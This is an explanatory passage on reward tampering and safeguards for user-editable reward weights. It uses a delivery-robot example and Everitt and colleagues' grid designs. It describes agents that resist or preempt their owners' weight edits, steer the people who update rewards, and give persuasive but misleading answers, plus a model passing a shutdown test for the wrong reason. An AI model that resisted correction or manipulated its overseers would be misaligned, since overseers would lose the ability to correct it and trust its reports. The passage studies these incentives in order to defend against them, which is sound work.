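A designer who edits weights before training can test the result before anyone depends on it. Testing doesn't guarantee that the weights are right, as the experts who tuned rewards for Hungry Thirsty showed, but it can reveal mistakes. A user who moves a slider on a working robot changes its behaviour immediately, and may discover a switching point only when the robot breaks the vase. The designer can also test the robot in many buildings and on many days, while the user sees only one building on one day.

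The agent's best choice can also change if its behaviour affects the edit. Suppose the robot starts a series of ten trips with wT = 1 and wB = 7. The owner watches the first trip and will double wT if the robot takes the long route. The robot would earn 4 points for that trip, then stay at the Dock and earn nothing more. If it takes the short route first, it earns only 1 point, but the owner leaves the weights alone. It can then take the long route on the other nine trips and earn 36 more points, for a total of 37. A robot that maximises its total over all ten trips will therefore break one vase on the first trip to keep the owner from changing the weights.

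The incentive depends on the period over which the robot adds up reward. If training maximises the reward of each trip separately, the long route still earns more, by 4 to 1. The robot in the ACORD study also had no incentive to influence the sliders during training, because the program moved them at random whatever the robot did.

### Reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study such incentives in general. Reward tampering is an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The agent may alter the reward function, steer the people who update it, or distort the information it receives. Their main example is a grid with rocks and diamonds, where the reward at each step is

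w_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the weights start out wrong and reward rocks. If the agent passes the user, the weights change to the correct values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also flip each weight between +1 and −1 by standing on a particular square. Everitt and colleagues work out how an optimal agent would behave under each of five designs.

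| Design | Weights used to score future outcomes | Behaviour on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | those in force at each future step | sets both weights to +1, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current weights, allowing for edits | those in force now; plans for later actions to follow any edit | avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current weights, ignoring edits | those in force now; plans as if no edit will change its later actions | doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
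| Direct learning | an estimate of what the user wants | visits the user at once, then pursues the right goal |
| Counterfactual | those the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | gathers diamonds |

The delivery robot's ten trips show how the first three designs differ. The standard robot breaks the vase on its first trip to protect its future reward. It would also gain by getting the owner to set both penalties to zero, since every later delivery would then score 10. A robot that uses its current weights but anticipates edits gains nothing from zero penalties, because it would still score later trips at wT = 1 and wB = 7. But it also breaks the vase on its first trip, because it predicts that the owner's edit would keep it at the Dock. A robot that ignores edits expects 40 points from taking the long route every time and 37 from starting with the short one,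 so it takes the long route, and the owner makes the edit.

Everitt and colleagues state the assumptions behind these results. A robot that uses its current weights and ignores edits has no incentive to influence the weights if two conditions hold. First, the weights must have no direct effect on the world. This condition fails if, for example, customers can inspect the weights and treat the robot differently as a result. Second, the reward for an outcome must depend only on the outcome, not on how the weights are set at the time.

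For the robot that allows for edits, the weights must also carry no information about the environment. For example, if the owner raises wT only when a lift is broken, the robot can learn from the edit that a lift is broken, and it may have a reason to get the owner to make that edit. Even when all three conditions hold, this robot may still have a reason to preserve its weights.

Direct learning and the counterfactual design remove the incentive to steer the result, but may leave an incentive to seek information. Seeking information is often useful, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might interrogate a user forcefully to learn more. Direct learning, like inverse reward design, also depends on an accurate model of how users behave. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. The counterfactual design has to predict what users would have done if the agent had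 followed a different policy.

A robot that readily accepts edits does nothing to protect its weights from accidental changes. Which of the two current-weight designs is better therefore depends on whether accidents or unwelcome resistance to edits would do more harm. Drawing on earlier analyses, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future edits, while some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of the actions the agent actually takes, may take them into account.

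The theory concerns incentives, which an agent may be unable to act on. The diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. Everitt and colleagues mention only as a hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' emotions to collect more likes. More direct evidence comes from a study by Wen and colleagues that Xu cites, in which language models trained on human feedback shifted from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones. Those models influenced people's ratings, which is close to influencing the weights people choose.

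### Checks for an editing interface

The simplest safeguard is to limit how far each weight can move. Suppose w holds the true weights, w′ the weights the user enters, and v and v′ the value vectors of their best policies. Because v′ scores at least as high as v under w′, the true reward lost satisfies

w·v − w·v′ ≤ (w − w′)·(v − v′)

If a slider limits the error in wT to 0.2, and the robot's courses differ by at most six steps, the robot can lose at most 1.2 points from a wrong setting.

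The designer can also choose a range of weights in which the best policy never changes. A policy that is best at every corner of the range is best throughout it, because the set of weights for which a policy is best is convex. For wT between 0.5 and 1.2 and wB between 5 and 8, the long route is best at all four corners, so no setting in this range makes the robot break a vase or stay at the Dock. The number of corners doubles with each added weight and reaches 1,024 for ten weights.

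The proof assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. For a neural network, researchers have to measure the range, as in the simulated arm study. That study mapped where training works but didn't test whether limits protect users.

If the range has to include a switching point, the designer should test the agent on both sides of it. With wB = 5, that means running the robot at wT = 1.2 and 1.3 and showing the owner both results. Solomon and colleagues tested part of this idea. Their participants were best at spotting a harmful update when they saw the two policies where their scores differed most. Pan and colleagues found that behaviour that was safe in a small network changed abruptly in a larger one, which is a reason to repeat such tests after any change in network size or training time.

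An agent can pass a safety test for the wrong reason. Çağatan and Zhao gave language models a task in which an agent should not avoid a square that may shut it down. One Qwen3 model scored well on the hidden safety measure, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect. Designers testing whether an agent accepts corrections should therefore vary how the correction appears.

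Pan and colleagues also tested detectors that automatically compare a new policy with a trusted one, which people have already found acceptable. The detectors measured how far the two policies' action probabilities differed in the same situations. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it gives a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which is 50% for guessing. One detector reached 81% and 89% on the two traffic misweightings but only 45% on the COVID-19 task, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Each task had 10 to 23 policies, so the percentages are rough. In an editing interface, such a detector would also flag intended changes, so it could prompt a review but couldn't replace one.

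For safety terms, a fixed limit gives a firmer guarantee than a bounded weight. If the designer allows no breakages and prevents the user from changing that limit, the robot takes the long route when wT is below 1.67 and stays at the Dock above that. The user can still make the robot useless but can't make it break a vase. However, the limit is only as reliable as the measurement of breakages, and the robot that sweeps up the pieces would satisfy it. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to optimising a reward freely, but their theoretical paper tests none of them. Singha points out that a constraint doesn't protect against errors in the reward itself.

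A record of edits helps the owner undo a mistake and trace its cause. Each entry should include the old and new weights, who changed them and when, which version of the policy was running, and what the user had seen the agent do beforehand. This last item matters most if the agent may be steering its users. To test for steering, the owner could adapt the counterfactual design and have some users set the weights after watching a fixed reference policy and others after watching the learning agent. If the two groups choose systematically different weights, the agent's behaviour has affected the edits. The difference may be innocent, because users who watch a slow robot learn something true about it, so someone still has to look at what each group saw. The case for such records rests on the theory of tampering, which Everitt and colleagues illustrate on a grid without human users.
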